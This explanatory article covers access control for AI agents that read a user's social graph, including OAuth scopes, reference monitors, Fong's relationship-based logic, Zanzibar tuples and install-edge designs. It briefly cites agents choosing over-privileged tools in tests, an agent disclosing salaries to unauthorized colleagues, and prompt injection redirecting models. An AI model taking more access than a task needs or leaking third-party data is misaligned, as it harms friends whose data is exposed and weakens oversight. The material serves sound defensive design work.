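# Relationship-based access control for AI agents that read a user's social graph

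## Third-party AI agents and the social graph

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) decides who may read a piece of data based on how the requester is connected to the data's owner. Social platforms have long applied it to people. For example, when a user marks a photo as visible to friends, the platform checks for a friendship before showing the photo to anyone else. Platforms now also receive requests from AI agents, which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes as large language models combined with tools, credentials and an objective, that can choose their own actions to pursue it. Many of these agents come from other companies. They read a user's account on that user's behalf, and a social account consists largely of information about other people.

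### What the graph holds

A social graph is a platform's record of its users (nodes) and the relationships between them (edges). Friendship edges run both ways, while follow edges run one way. Facebook popularized the term in 2007, when it opened its platform to outside developers and let their software use the graph.

Four people are enough to show most of the difficulties. Ana is friends with Ben and with Chloe, and Ben is also friends with Dev. There are no other friendships among them. Ben has written a post and Chloe has uploaded a photo, and each has left the item open to their own friends. Ben is the owner of the post and Chloe the owner of the photo, meaning that the platform assigns the item to them. When the four log in themselves, this is what they can open:

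| | Ben's post | Chloe's photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes, as Ben's friend | yes, as Chloe's friend |
| Ben | yes, as owner | no |
| Chloe | no | yes, as owner |
| Dev | yes, as Ben's friend | no |

Ana and Dev use the same third-party agent. Ben and Chloe do not use it and may not know that their friends do.

Ana's account holds a lot of information about Ben and Chloe. Her friend list contains facts about them as well as her, because each connection involves two people. Other people wrote half of her messages. Chloe may appear in photos that Ana uploaded, and friends may have shared a phone number or an email address on their profiles with Ana and a few others. The account may also hold less obvious information about other people. For example, *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE*, a developer page from X (formerly Twitter), lists permissions for reading which accounts a user has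 muted or blocked and who is on the user's private lists.

An agent can use all this to help its user. If Ana asks for help choosing a birthday present for Ben, Ben's posts are the obvious place to look. Agents perform better the more they know about a user, and perhaps about the user's friends, family and colleagues, according to KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story from October 2026.

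### How an agent reads a friend's post

Outside software once got into an account by asking for the password. The app then had to store the password and could reach everything behind it, and the user could shut out one app only by changing the password for all of them. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out the standard that most platforms now use instead. With an agent as the outside software, a read goes like this:

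1. Ana connects her account. The agent sends her browser to the platform's own login page, along with a list of the permissions it wants. She logs in there, so the agent never handles her password, and she approves or refuses the request.
2. The platform issues a token. It first sends the browser back with a short-lived code (on X the code lasts 30 seconds), and the agent exchanges the code for an access token. A token is a string of characters that stands for certain permissions, called scopes, over a certain period.
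3. The agent calls an interface. The model itself does not touch the network. It works from a list of available tools and writes out a structured request, for example to fetch Ben's latest posts. Ordinary software around the model then sends the request to the platform with Ana's token attached. The platform checks the token and returns the data.
4. The returned text enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces its next output. Ben's words can now affect the answer Ana gets, and also which tool the agent calls next, a feedback step that Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, include in their account of tool use.

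The token in step 2 is usually a bearer token. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who possesses such a token can use it without further proof of identity or intent. Every action that the scope permits looks the same to the platform.

On X, the whole sequence now takes little work. Developers who wanted to connect an assistant to X used to build and host their own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI models, and handle the login themselves. *X simplifie l'intégration IA avec un serveur MCP hébergé* (Begeek, 2026) reported in July 2026 that X had begun hosting such a server. X tells users to run a small program on their own computer. The program opens a browser for a single login, then stores the token, renews it automatically and attaches a fresh one to every call. Claude, Cursor or another assistant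 can then look up users and search the full archive with the permissions of the user's own account. X also lists reading a given user's posts, timeline and mentions, and seeing who liked a post, among the things an assistant can do. The token stays on the user's machine, but the posts usually go to the assistant provider's servers, where most assistants run their models.

An X access token expires after two hours by default, but an app that has requested the `offline.access` scope can keep obtaining new tokens until the user revokes its access. An app that Ana authorizes in March could therefore read a post that Ben writes in November.

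### Why scopes are coarse

Suppose that Ana's platform offers a scope called "read friends' posts". The scope names a category of data but can't specify which friend's posts the agent may read, which of those posts, or for what purpose. An agent that obtained the scope to find Ben a present can use it to read everything Ben has shared with friends about his health, and then do the same for every other friend Ana has. This coarseness starts with the format. In Hardt's standard, a scope value is a list of words separated by spaces. The platform chooses the words, and each one adds a further range of access.

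X comes close to this imaginary scope. Its `tweet.read` permission covers all the posts the user can view, including those from protected accounts, whose owners approve each follower. `dm.read` covers all the direct messages the user can view. Ben's decision to protect his account still has some effect, since Ana's agent can see no more than Ana can. But `tweet.read` doesn't distinguish his protected posts from public ones.

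Meta's categories are much narrower. In its permissions reference for developers, `user_friends` returns only friends who use the same app, and `user_posts` and `user_photos` cover only what the app's own user has posted or uploaded. No permission covers friends' posts. Under these rules, Ana's agent could not read Ben's post or Chloe's photo, and neither friend would appear in the friend list it received. This protects them well, but it also prevents the agent from helping with the birthday present. The agent could still see a photo of Chloe that Ana had uploaded. So the example of Ana and her friends describes a platform more like X than Facebook.

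Meta controls the purpose of data access through usage rules and app review rather than through the token. Each permission comes with a description of allowed usage. For example, an app with basic access to Threads, Meta's text-based network, may display a user's posts only to that user. Meta reviews most apps before it lets them use such permissions on other people's data. If an app passes the review and later shows the posts to someone else, it breaks Meta's rules, but its token works as before.

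Sharma and colleagues think that writing finer scopes cannot work, and their argument applies fairly well to social data. They separate an operator, such as "transfer money", from its operands, such as "$100" and "Bob". A scope authorizes the operator but does not restrict the operands. When they simulated calls that kept the operator but changed the amount or the recipient, every call passed the scope check. Splitting the scope up does not help much, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. Ana would need a separate permission for each combination of friend, kind of item and purpose. Asking her to confirm every call is no better, since people who get many such requests turn on automatic approval.

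Their own proposal determines the permitted calls from the task the user typed. On a benchmark covering banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping, it accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. This is strong protection against an agent that strays from its instructions. It protects Ben less, because the task contains only what Ana wants. If she types "summarize everything Ben has posted this year", the method permits the agent to read all of those posts.

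A separate check has to account for what Ben wants. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but do not define what the user is allowed to do. Before it hands over Ben's post, a platform must therefore establish both that the token covers posts of this kind and that Ana herself may open this one. Meta's *Permissions with Facebook Login* describes a combination of this sort, in which a person's privacy settings and the app's requested permissions together determine what the app can access. The check on Ana's own access takes relationships into account, and ReBAC is the formal rule for carrying it out.

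### The component that refuses

A reference monitor is the component that allows or refuses each request. Security engineers usually trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. Every request must pass through the monitor, and it must be tamperproof and small enough to test completely. On a social platform, the natural place for it is the server that answers the agent's calls.

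The language model would make a poor reference monitor. It fails the third condition because it is far too large to test completely. The text it reads may also contain instructions that an outsider planted to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat the model's output as a proposal that another part of the system must authorize.

A monitor also needs a standard for how much to allow. The usual one is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. The classic source is Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper. For the birthday present, least privilege might mean access to a few months of Ben's posts, but not to Ana's messages or Chloe's photo.

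Agents do not reliably limit themselves to the access they need when they have a choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a tool with less access would have been enough. The test covered tool choice in general, so the rate for social data could be higher or lower. The result is still a reason to enforce the limit in the monitor instead of relying on the agent to limit itself.

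### Five parties, three of them in the protocol

Hardt's standard defines four roles. The client is the outside software, the resource server holds the data, the authorization server issues tokens, and the resource owner is whoever can grant access. On a social platform, one company normally runs both servers, so the three parties are the user, the agent's provider and the platform. The name "resource owner" is misleading here because when Ana connects her account, she fills that role for everything the token gives access to, including a post that Ben wrote and a photo that Chloe took.

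Ana's friend Ben is a fourth party, and the protocol defines no role for him. He chose a setting with human readers in mind, and he never sees the screen where Ana approves the agent. Broader models of agent security can also leave him out. Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties to an agent's action in layers of authority and put "human users or data subjects" together at the top. That grouping is reasonable when an employee's agent sorts the employee's own files, but in a social graph the user and the data subject are often different people, who may want different things.

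The fifth party is the audience, everyone who will see the agent's answer. Often this is only Ana, but if she has the agent reply in a group chat, the audience is the whole group. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a workplace example in which a chief financial officer lets an agent answer questions in a shared channel. The agent, working with the officer's access to salary data, discloses salaries to colleagues who have no right to see them. Every read passes the permission check, and the disclosure happens afterwards, in the answer.

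Sometimes one company is both platform and provider, as Meta is with its agent, Muse. Such a platform can check permissions when the agent fetches a post and again before the agent shows someone an answer, because both happen on its own systems. With a third-party agent, the platform can check only the request for Ben's post, because everything after that happens on the provider's systems. The provider can add its own limits. OpenFGA's *Authorization for Agents*, the documentation for an open-source permissions system, advises developers who work with outside services to restrict an agent's access further than the external credential does. The provider decides whether to do this, and Ben has no dealings with the provider.

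With Ana's token, the agent can fetch both Ben's post and Chloe's photo. With Dev's token, it can fetch Ben's post but not Chloe's photo. This matches what Ana and Dev could open themselves, and a platform might reasonably stop there. However, Ana's task may require much less than she can see. Ben and Chloe also shared their items with friends, not with their friends' software, and the same agent may answer Dev a minute after reading Chloe's photo for Ana. These concerns leave open what the agent should be able to read, and for whom.

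## How relationship-based access control decides a request

When Ana's agent requests Ben's post, the platform must check whether Ana herself may open it. Older access-control models handle this check awkwardly. An access control list names each permitted reader, so Ben would have to edit the list on every post whenever he gained or lost a friend. Role-based access control, which is common in companies, gives permissions to roles such as "manager" and then assigns those roles to people. But a single platform-wide "friend" role wouldn't work, because Ana is Ben's friend and not Dev's. Cheng, Park and Sandhu (2016), in *An Access Control Model for Online Social Networks Using User-to-User Relationships*, point out that the privileged group differs for every user, so the platform would need a role called "friend of Ben", another called "friend of Dev", and so on. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based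 Access Control*, describes role-based systems that developers had already extended this way, with roles such as manager(john) for whoever manages John. He proposed storing the relationship itself and using it to decide access.

### From Gates to Fong

Carrie Gates coined the term "relationship-based access control" in a 2007 paper, *Access Control Requirements for Web 2.0 Security and Privacy*, which called for access control "based on interpersonal relationships". Fong's survey of earlier work includes two systems from 2006 that already granted access according to the distance and strength of ties in a social network. In 2011, Fong introduced a general model with a precise rule for deciding requests and a language for writing policies.

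ReBAC predates Zanzibar, although some recent papers credit Zanzibar as its origin. Zanzibar is the system that checks permissions for Google Drive, YouTube and other Google services. Google described it twelve years after Gates's paper, and Pang, Cáceres and colleagues (2019) write in *Zanzibar* that most elements of the design "have their roots in previous research". Zanzibar is important because it showed related ideas working at enormous scale and gave other developers a design to copy.

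### The rule

Fong starts with a social graph G in which each edge has a type and a direction. "Parent" and "friend" are different types, and an edge from a child to a parent differs from one that runs the other way. Every item has one owner u and one policy P. When a requester v asks for the item, the platform looks up u and P, and it grants access if

P(u, v, G) is true.

P takes the owner, the requester and the graph as inputs and returns yes or no. It has no input for the purpose of the request, the software that sent it or the number of items the requester has already read. Fong notes that a real system could combine this rule with others, such as roles, but he studies it on its own.

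The "owner" here is the person from whom the platform measures the relationship, though someone else may have chosen the policy. An administrator can impose a policy, as a health authority might for patient records, or the owner can write one freely. Most social platforms fall between the two and let the owner pick from a short menu, such as "friends" or "friends of friends", and Ben and Chloe both picked "friends".

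### A language for policies

A policy has to be written down in some exact form before a computer can test it. Fong uses a modal logic, a kind of logic that describes a network from the position of one node. It helps to read a formula from left to right as directions for a walk that starts at the owner. The language has five building blocks:

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | always |
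| a | the person reached so far is the requester |
| ¬φ | φ is false |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ is true, or ψ is true, or both are |
| ⟨i⟩φ | the person reached has at least one i-neighbour for whom φ is true |

φ and ψ stand for any formula, and i stands for a relationship type. The formula in the last row, ⟨i⟩φ, is true for u, v and G if an i-edge runs from u to some person u′ and φ is true for u′, v and G. The walk moves from u to u′, while the requester v and the graph G stay the same. "And" (∧) can be built from "not" and "or", and [i]φ, which means that every i-neighbour satisfies φ, can be built from "not" and ⟨i⟩.

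Three familiar policies then look like this:

- Friends: ⟨friend⟩ a
- Friends of friends: ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a
- Everyone except a parent: ¬⟨parent⟩ a

A formula has a more literal meaning than the English phrase it translates. Suppose Ben sets the policy ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a on his post. Two friendship steps from Ben lead through Ana to Chloe, or back to Ben himself, but never to his friends Ana and Dev, because neither of them shares a friend with him. The policy would therefore admit Chloe, whom Ben doesn't know, and refuse Ana and Dev. People who say "friends of friends" normally mean friends as well, so *Relationship-Based Access Control for OpenMRS* (2015), which applies Fong's model to a medical-records system, defines the relationship as a path of length two or less. In Fong's language, that is ⟨friend⟩(a ∨ ⟨friend⟩ a).

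The first formula, ⟨friend⟩ a, has a similar problem, because Ben is not his own friend and it would deny him access to his own post. The "friends" setting in the running example is therefore a ∨ ⟨friend⟩ a, meaning the owner or a friend of the owner.

A negative policy such as "everyone except a parent" wrongly grants access when the graph is missing a parent edge. If the platform has recorded no parent edge between Ben and his mother, ¬⟨parent⟩ a is true for her and she gets access. Under the "friends" policy, a missing friendship leads to a refusal, which is the safer mistake.

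### Two requests, step by step

Ana asks for Ben's post, which carries the policy a ∨ ⟨friend⟩ a.

1. The platform looks up the post and finds its owner and policy. It sets u to Ben and v to Ana.
2. It tests the left half, a, at Ben. The requester is Ana, so this half is false.
3. The right half begins with ⟨friend⟩, so the platform fetches Ben's friends, who are Ana and Dev.
4. It tests a at Ana. She is the requester, so the formula is true. One suitable friend is enough, and the platform grants access without testing Dev.

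Dev asks for Chloe's photo, which carries the same policy. The platform starts at Chloe, who isn't Dev, so the left half of the policy is false. For the right half, the platform fetches Chloe's friends and finds only Ana, who isn't Dev either. Nobody is left to test, so the platform refuses the request.

If Chloe relaxed her setting to include friends of friends, the platform would continue from Ana to Ana's friends, Ben and Chloe. Ben could then open the photo, but Dev still couldn't, since he is three friendships away from Chloe. Anyone Ana befriended next week could also open it without Chloe doing anything, because her policy sets a rule rather than a fixed list of readers. Fong regards this as a strength of the model, because Chloe can rely on her friends to decide who gets in.

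All this works the same way whether Ana taps on the post or her agent requests it with her token, because the platform sets v to Ana in both cases.

### What the language cannot count

Chloe might prefer to admit only those strangers who share at least two friends with her. The obvious attempt is to write the two-step condition twice and join the copies with "and":

⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a ∧ ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a

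A policy that tries to require two common friends by stating the condition "we have a friend in common" twice would not work. Ben and Chloe have only one common friend, Ana, but Ben gets access because Ana satisfies both halves of the policy. *Relationship-Based Access Control Policies and Their Policy Languages* (Fong and Siahaan, 2011) uses a similar formula to show that the original policy language cannot count common friends. The language also cannot require that the owner and requester belong to a close-knit group in which everyone knows everyone. The paper adds features to the language that make both kinds of policy possible.

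*Relationship-Based Access Control: Its Expression and Enforcement Through Hybrid Logic* (Bruns, Fong and colleagues, 2012) provides a neater fix. Hybrid logic lets a formula name a person it has reached, so a policy can name the first common friend y and then require another common friend who isn't y. Naming also allows exceptions for individuals, such as all friends except Alice, and keeps the formulas short, whereas the earlier counting method made them grow exponentially.

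### What a check costs

The platform tests a formula by starting at the owner and fetching neighbours only as the formula requires them, so it doesn't need to look at the whole graph. According to Bruns and colleagues, the alternative of computing every person for whom a formula holds is impractical on a graph the size of Facebook's, even with an efficient method.

Still, the work grows quickly with each step. Cheng and colleagues cite a figure of about 190 friends for an average Facebook user. If everyone, including Ben, has 190 friends, the platform needs to read one friend list to check a "friends" policy. For a policy that extends to friends of friends, it may have to read 191 lists (Ben's own and one for each of his friends). A third step brings the total to 36,291. These are worst cases, and they arise mainly with refusals, because the platform can grant access as soon as it finds one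 suitable path but must check every possible path before it refuses.

Because friendship is mutual, the platform can test for a common friend by comparing the owner's friend list with the requester's, which means reading two lists instead of 191. Bruns and colleagues suggest a general version, a search that starts from both ends of the path, but leave it for others to develop.

Cheng and colleagues measured how long policy checks took on artificial networks of 1,000 users. One- and two-step policies took a manageable amount of time. In extreme cases, such as very dense networks, a three-step search could take longer than users would tolerate, so they recommend a time limit. A platform that adopts one should refuse the request when time runs out. If it instead treated the unfinished search as finding no path, a policy that requires there to be no path could wrongly grant access.

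Their tests also show that a generous distance limit gives little protection. In a network where each user had ten randomly chosen friends, 1% of pairs were within one step of each other, 10.5% within two, 67.3% within three and all of them within four. Real friendships cluster much more than random ones, so the share of pairs within reach grows somewhat more slowly with each step. But Cheng and colleagues cite an average distance of 4.74 between Facebook users, so a policy that allowed five steps there would admit a large part of the network.

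### Relationships that last as long as a task

A friendship on a social platform normally holds everywhere until someone ends it. Fong also wanted relationships that hold only for a particular job. In his full model, each request therefore takes place in an access context. The contexts form a tree, and each stores its own edges. For each request, the platform builds G from the edges in the request's context and in every context above it.

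Fong's main example is a health-record system. A general practitioner refers a patient with heart trouble to a cardiologist. The cardiologist opens a context for the case under the hospital's context, and the two doctors record a referral edge in it. The policy on the patient's records grants access to the patient's general practitioner and anyone that practitioner has made a referral to, so the cardiologist can read the records without asking the patient again. When the hospital closes the case, it removes the context, which deletes the referral edge and ends the cardiologist's access.

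An edge's place in the tree affects how it can be removed. In the same example, the patient falls into a coma and the doctor records the patient's wife as the person who may act for him. That edge goes into the root context, which nobody can remove, so someone has to remember to delete the edge itself when he recovers. Similarly, someone has to remember to revoke an app's standing permission to renew its token when the app no longer needs it.

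Contexts limit how long an edge lasts better than they limit which records it exposes. The referral edge connects two doctors and does not identify the patient. Suppose the cardiologist, working in the context of this case, asks for the records of a different patient of the same general practitioner. A path runs from that patient through the practitioner to the cardiologist, so Fong's rule grants the request. To prevent this, the system would have to tie each case context to one patient's records, which the rule does not do. A temporary edge between Ana and an agent would have the same problem, because it would not specify whose posts the agent needed.

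A new context also cannot take relationships away, because a child context always inherits all of its parent's edges. If Ana opened a context for choosing Ben's present, she would still be Chloe's friend there and could still see Chloe's photo. Under policies without a "not", extra edges can only add access. With a "not", the platform could use an extra edge to block access. Chloe's policy might admit friends except those with a "withheld" edge, and the platform could add such an edge between Chloe and Ana for the duration of the task. But Chloe's policy would have to provide for that edge in advance, and the platform would have to choose the context itself. Fong leaves that choice to the user, so software acting for Ana could make the request from the root, where nothing is withheld.

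### Path patterns, thresholds and tuples

Fong's language is one of several ways to write relationship policies. Cheng, Park and Sandhu describe whole paths with patterns. Barbara Carminati and colleagues set limits on distance and trust in papers that began in 2006. Zanzibar stores relationships between people and objects. The table shows how each would express a policy that admits friends and friends of friends.

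| Model | Friends and friends of friends | What it handles best |
|---|---|---|
| Fong | ⟨friend⟩(a ∨ ⟨friend⟩ a) | exact sequences of relationship types |
| Cheng and colleagues | (f+, 2) | paths of varying length and mixed types |
| Carminati and colleagues | type friend, length at most 2, trust at least 0.5 | strong and weak ties |
| Pang and colleagues | a group that contains other groups | sharing of individual items |

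The path patterns are regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text. In (f+, 2), f stands for a friend edge, the plus sign means "one or more", and 2 is the maximum number of steps. An asterisk means "zero or more" and a question mark means "zero or one". Cheng and colleagues describe their patterns as being as expressive as the logical languages but easier to use, because one pattern can replace a list of separate paths. In their example, a person wants to show a résumé to people outside their own company. The policy fffc ∧ ¬(fc) admits the co-workers (c) of distant friends and excludes the co-workers of direct friends, who might mention the résumé at the office.

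The same English sentence can lead to different decisions in the two systems. Under Fong's rule, ¬⟨parent⟩ a admits every stranger who isn't a parent. Cheng and colleagues' system denies access by default, and a prohibition alone grants nothing, so Ben would also need a policy that admits someone. Denying by default is a sensible precaution when the graph is incomplete. Their system also accepts policies from more parties, so the requester, the owner and the platform can each have one that applies to the same request. A parent could then restrict what a child may open, but the platform would need a way to resolve conflicts between policies.

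Carminati and colleagues attach a trust level to each edge. In their early system, as Fong describes it, a policy specifies a relationship type, a maximum path length and a minimum trust level for the whole path. Suppose Chloe rates her trust in Ana at 0.9, Ana rates hers in Ben at 0.6, and the platform multiplies the ratings. The path from Chloe to Ben then scores 0.54, so Ben can open Chloe's photo if her threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6. Trust levels separate close friends from acquaintances, which a plain friend edge can't do. However, someone has to supply the ratings, and here Ana's rating of Ben affects whether he can see Chloe's photo. Carminati and colleagues' later system also relied on the judgement of the owner's contacts, by taking a weighted average of the trust levels between those contacts and the requester. Fong avoids numbers and suggests separate edge types, such as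 "acquaintance" and "friend", for platforms that need degrees of closeness.

Zanzibar looks quite different. It stores short records called tuples, each of which links an object, a relation and a user. Ben's post might need four of them (Google uses numbers for users, but names are easier to read):

```
post:71#owner@ben
post:71#viewer@group:bens_friends#member
group:bens_friends#member@ana
group:bens_friends#member@dev
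```

The second line makes every member of a group a viewer of the post. To check whether Ana may view it, Zanzibar follows that line to the group and finds her there. A service can also set general rules, for example that every owner of a post counts as a viewer, so it doesn't have to store a separate tuple for each case. Other rules pass permissions from a folder to the documents inside it. Policies can combine sets of users by union, intersection and exclusion, which correspond roughly to "or", "and" and "and not".

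Pang and colleagues describe a system that stores more than two trillion access control lists and handles millions of checks per second, answering over 95% of them within 10 milliseconds. Long chains of nested groups are among the harder cases, for much the same reason that long relationship paths are hard in Fong's model.

Fong's model grants access based on a person's relationship with the item's owner, while Zanzibar uses the person's relationship with the object itself. In Zanzibar, Ben's friendships affect access only because the service has stored them as a group, and Chloe could give Dev access to one photo with a single tuple even though they have never met. An object can also have several owners, or none. This flexibility suits shared documents and gives a platform more freedom in deciding what a "user" is, but it also makes it easier to grant access that reflects no social relationship.

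OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?* explains that a relationship-based access control system can list all the objects of a given kind that a user may reach, as well as check one user's access to one object. For Ana, that list would include every friend's post she can see, and her agent could fetch all of those posts if its token were as broad as her own access.

### What the model takes for granted

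These models differ in notation and in the computation they require, but a platform that applies them to social data relies on five assumptions. An AI agent makes each assumption less likely to hold.

1. Edges reflect trust. Fong and Siahaan treat a short distance, or a large number of common friends, as a measure of how much two people trust each other. Yet Fong himself thought ReBAC particularly suited to fields such as medicine, where relationships come from the structure of the work and not from users' subjective assessments. Friendships on a social platform depend heavily on such assessments.

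2. Both sides have agreed to the edge. On Facebook, one person sends an invitation and the other accepts. Fong mentions Google Buzz, a former social network, as a contrasting case in which the platform might derive relationships from user data without asking anyone. His rule treats an edge in the same way whatever its origin.

3. Each item has one owner. Fong assumes exactly one stakeholder per item and leaves shared ownership to future work. If Chloe's photo also shows Ben, her policy alone determines who can open it.

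4. The requester is one person in the graph. Cheng and colleagues define the accessing user as "a human being", and they concede that someone with a second account can evade a policy meant to exclude them. Bruns and colleagues do allow for several requesters, such as a friend and a parent who must ask together. But an agent that makes a request for Ana and then another for Dev is a different case, because it has no single position from which to measure a relationship.

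5. The decision ends at the read. In Fong's model, a request produces a yes or a no and changes nothing in the stored state, so the platform's graph is the same after Ana has read Ben's post as before. If Ben later ends the friendship, the platform will refuse her next request. The model has no rule for the copy that her agent already holds.

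## Representing an agent in the relationship graph

Fong's rule grants a request if P(u, v, G) is true, where v is the person asking. When Ana's agent asks for Ben's post, the platform has to decide who v is. It can set v to Ana and ignore the agent. It can add the agent to the graph, join it to Ana with an edge, and look for a path from Ben to the agent. Or it can check Ana and the agent separately and require both to pass. This choice determines whether Ben can treat Ana differently from her agent, and whether Ana can give the agent less access than she has.

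### Borrowing the user's identity

In the simplest design, the platform sets v to Ana. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this impersonation. Within any limits set by the token, such as a scope, an expiry time or a single use, the software has the user's rights and is indistinguishable from the user. Under delegation, by contrast, the software keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the user and the software.

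Under this design, the platform grants the agent's request for Ben's post because Ana is his friend. It would also grant a request for Chloe's photo, although the photo is unrelated to Ben's birthday present.

The platform can normally identify the app that holds the token, because it issued the token to that app. But the relationship check doesn't take the app as an input, so Ben can't write a policy that admits Ana and keeps out her agent.

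An important advantage of borrowing is that the agent can never read more than its user can, but it can still read far more than it needs. Cheng, Park and Sandhu (2013), in *Preserving User Privacy from Third-party Applications in Online Social Networks*, observed that apps usually had the same reach through the social graph as their users. They cite a 2008 survey by Felt and Evans in which 91% of the top 150 Facebook apps had unnecessary access to private data. Facebook's permissions are much narrower now, but the figure gives an idea of what developers collect when a platform lets them.

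### An install edge between a user and an app

Cheng and colleagues treat installing an app as forming a relationship with it. The app becomes a node in the graph, and an install edge joins it to each person who has installed it. Ben is Ana's friend and Ana has installed the agent, so a path runs from Ben through Ana to the agent.

In this design, Ben's ordinary "friends" setting doesn't give the agent access. If the platform sets v to the agent and tests a ∨ ⟨friend⟩ a, the formula is false, because the agent is neither Ben nor one of his friends. To give the agent access, Ben needs a policy that includes the install edge, which in Fong's notation would be ⟨friend⟩⟨install⟩ a. He can therefore decide separately whether to give access to his friends and to their software.

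In the 2013 framework, a request consists of the app that makes it, an action and a target. A policy has four parts:

⟨action, target, (start, path rule), module types⟩

The action is the kind of access, such as reading data or sending a notification. The target is the data item, and it stays blank when the action is aimed at a person. The third part tells the platform where to start in the graph and which relationships to follow. The last part lists the components of the app that may have the access. These are the main path rules:

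| Start | Path rule | What the path reaches |
|---|---|---|
| owner | install | apps the owner has installed |
| owner | friend·install | apps the owner's friends have installed |
| requester (the app) | install·friend | friends of the people who installed the app |
| any of these | ∅ | only the starting node |

"Friend" here covers any direct relationship between two users, and the language also allows longer paths.

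The rules friend·install and install·friend can describe the same two edges from opposite ends. Ben would use friend·install to control what his friends' apps may do with his data, while Ana would use install·friend to control what her own apps may do with her friends.

Cheng and colleagues write that before this, users had in effect let their friends choose which apps to trust. Under their framework, when Ana's agent requests Ben's email address, the platform checks both Ben's policy on his friends' apps and Ana's policy on her own apps. The paper gives no rule for resolving a conflict between the two. The safest reading is that both policies must permit the access, since otherwise Ana could override Ben.

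### Keeping private data inside the platform

The list of module types matters because the framework divides an app into two components. The internal component runs on the platform's servers and the external one on the developer's. Cheng and colleagues assume that users can trust the platform but perhaps not the developer.

Their rules for data follow from this. An app never receives private data that it doesn't need, but the user can choose whether it receives non-private data that it doesn't need. Data that the app needs may go to the external component if it isn't private. If it is private, only the internal component may process it.

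The internal component can contain four types of module:

| What the module may send outside | Written by the platform | Written by the app's developer |
|---|---|---|
| system calls only | M1 | M2 |
| system calls and non-private data | M3 | M4 |

A system call triggers an action but carries no information about users. For example, an app's external server can request a notification, and an M1 or M2 module can send it to Alice's friends and report that it has finished, without the developer learning who those friends are. No module may send private data outside, and the platform is supposed to verify each module's behaviour.

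In the paper's main example, Bob plays a game and wants to keep his date of birth from its developer. His policy is:

⟨access, dateofbirth, (owner, install), {M1, M2}⟩

When the game's M2 module requests the date, the platform starts at Bob, follows an install edge and reaches the game. M2 is in the permitted set, so the platform grants the request. When the game's external server makes the same request, the same path exists, but the platform refuses because the server isn't in the set. It also refuses M3 and M4.

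The game requests Bob's age for a customer survey. Under this policy, the survey would have to run entirely inside the platform, because M1 and M2 can't send out any user data, even an age. If the developer needed to receive ages, Bob would have to admit M3 or M4, and the platform would have to classify his age as non-private.

Bob also has a policy for games that his friends installed:

⟨access, emailaddress, (owner, friend·install), {M1, M2, M3, M4}⟩

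The platform now starts at Bob and goes to a friend, then to the friend's game. Any internal module may use Bob's email address, perhaps to send him an invitation, but the external server may not receive it. M3 and M4 can send other data outside, so Bob depends on the platform having checked that they don't include his address.

Suppose Ben writes the same policy for his posts. Ana's agent runs on its provider's servers, so it counts as external. When it requests one of Ben's posts, the platform finds the path through Ana but refuses because Ben's list doesn't include "external". If Ben adds "external" to the list and Ana's own policy also allows it, the platform grants the request.

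The paper outlines this design but doesn't report building or testing it. It also doesn't address covert channels, which leak data indirectly. For instance, a malicious M2 module might reveal Bob's birthday through the timing of its system calls.

### When the external component is a language model

The division works well when an app's server can do its job without private data. A game server, for example, needs Bob's keystrokes but not his birthday. But a language model choosing a present for Ben needs to read his posts. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the agent can't do the task when the posts have to stay inside the platform.

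When Ana's agent reads Ben's post as Ana, sending the post to the agent's provider is also a separate act. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) treats the use of a hosted processor as a disclosure that needs its own permission. By that standard, Ana's right to read the post doesn't settle whether the provider may receive it.

A platform could preserve the division by running the model itself and showing the answer to Ana on its own pages. The provider would have to hand over its model or use the platform's, which would make the agent much less independent. Nobody can test a language model completely, so the platform couldn't verify its behaviour the way Cheng and colleagues assume and would have to block its outgoing connections. Treating the model as an M4 module would be risky, because a model allowed to send out "non-private" text could include Ben's news in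 it.

Another possibility is to send less detail. Shehab, Squicciarini and colleagues (2012), in *Access control for online social networks third party applications*, let users choose how precisely an app sees each part of their profile. An app that recommends nearby shops might get a zip code instead of a street address. Each attribute i has a sensitivity Φᵢ, which the user sets, and a level of detail hᵢ, where 0 means hidden. The total risk is proportional to

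Σ Φᵢhᵢ.

If Ana gives her address a sensitivity of 3 and her age a sensitivity of 1, showing the address at level 1 and the age at level 2 gives a score of 5. Showing the address at level 3 instead raises it to 11. Shehab and colleagues model an app as a series of states that require different attributes, and use a shortest-path search to find the least revealing way to reach the service the user wants. Facebook users who tried a simulated version responded positively.

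This works for an address, which has obvious levels of detail that a post lacks. The platform could use an internal model to turn Ben's posts into a short list of his interests and send that to the agent. But the list would still contain information about Ben, and someone would have to decide whether it was safe to release. Cheng and colleagues left that problem out of their paper.

For most third-party agents, then, the module types let Ben choose only whether friends' agents may receive his posts at all. This control is coarser than the framework was meant to provide, but Ben doesn't have even that choice when the agent uses Ana's identity.

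### Checking the user, the agent and the owner

The agent can also have its own identity and rights. OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* shows how to do this in an issue tracker, where a principal is any party that can hold permissions. The developer allows agents in some of the places where the model already allows users. A single tuple then makes an agent called triage-bot a member of a project, which lets it read the project's issues but not delete them. OpenFGA recommends this for agents that work inside a company's own application and need lasting permissions.

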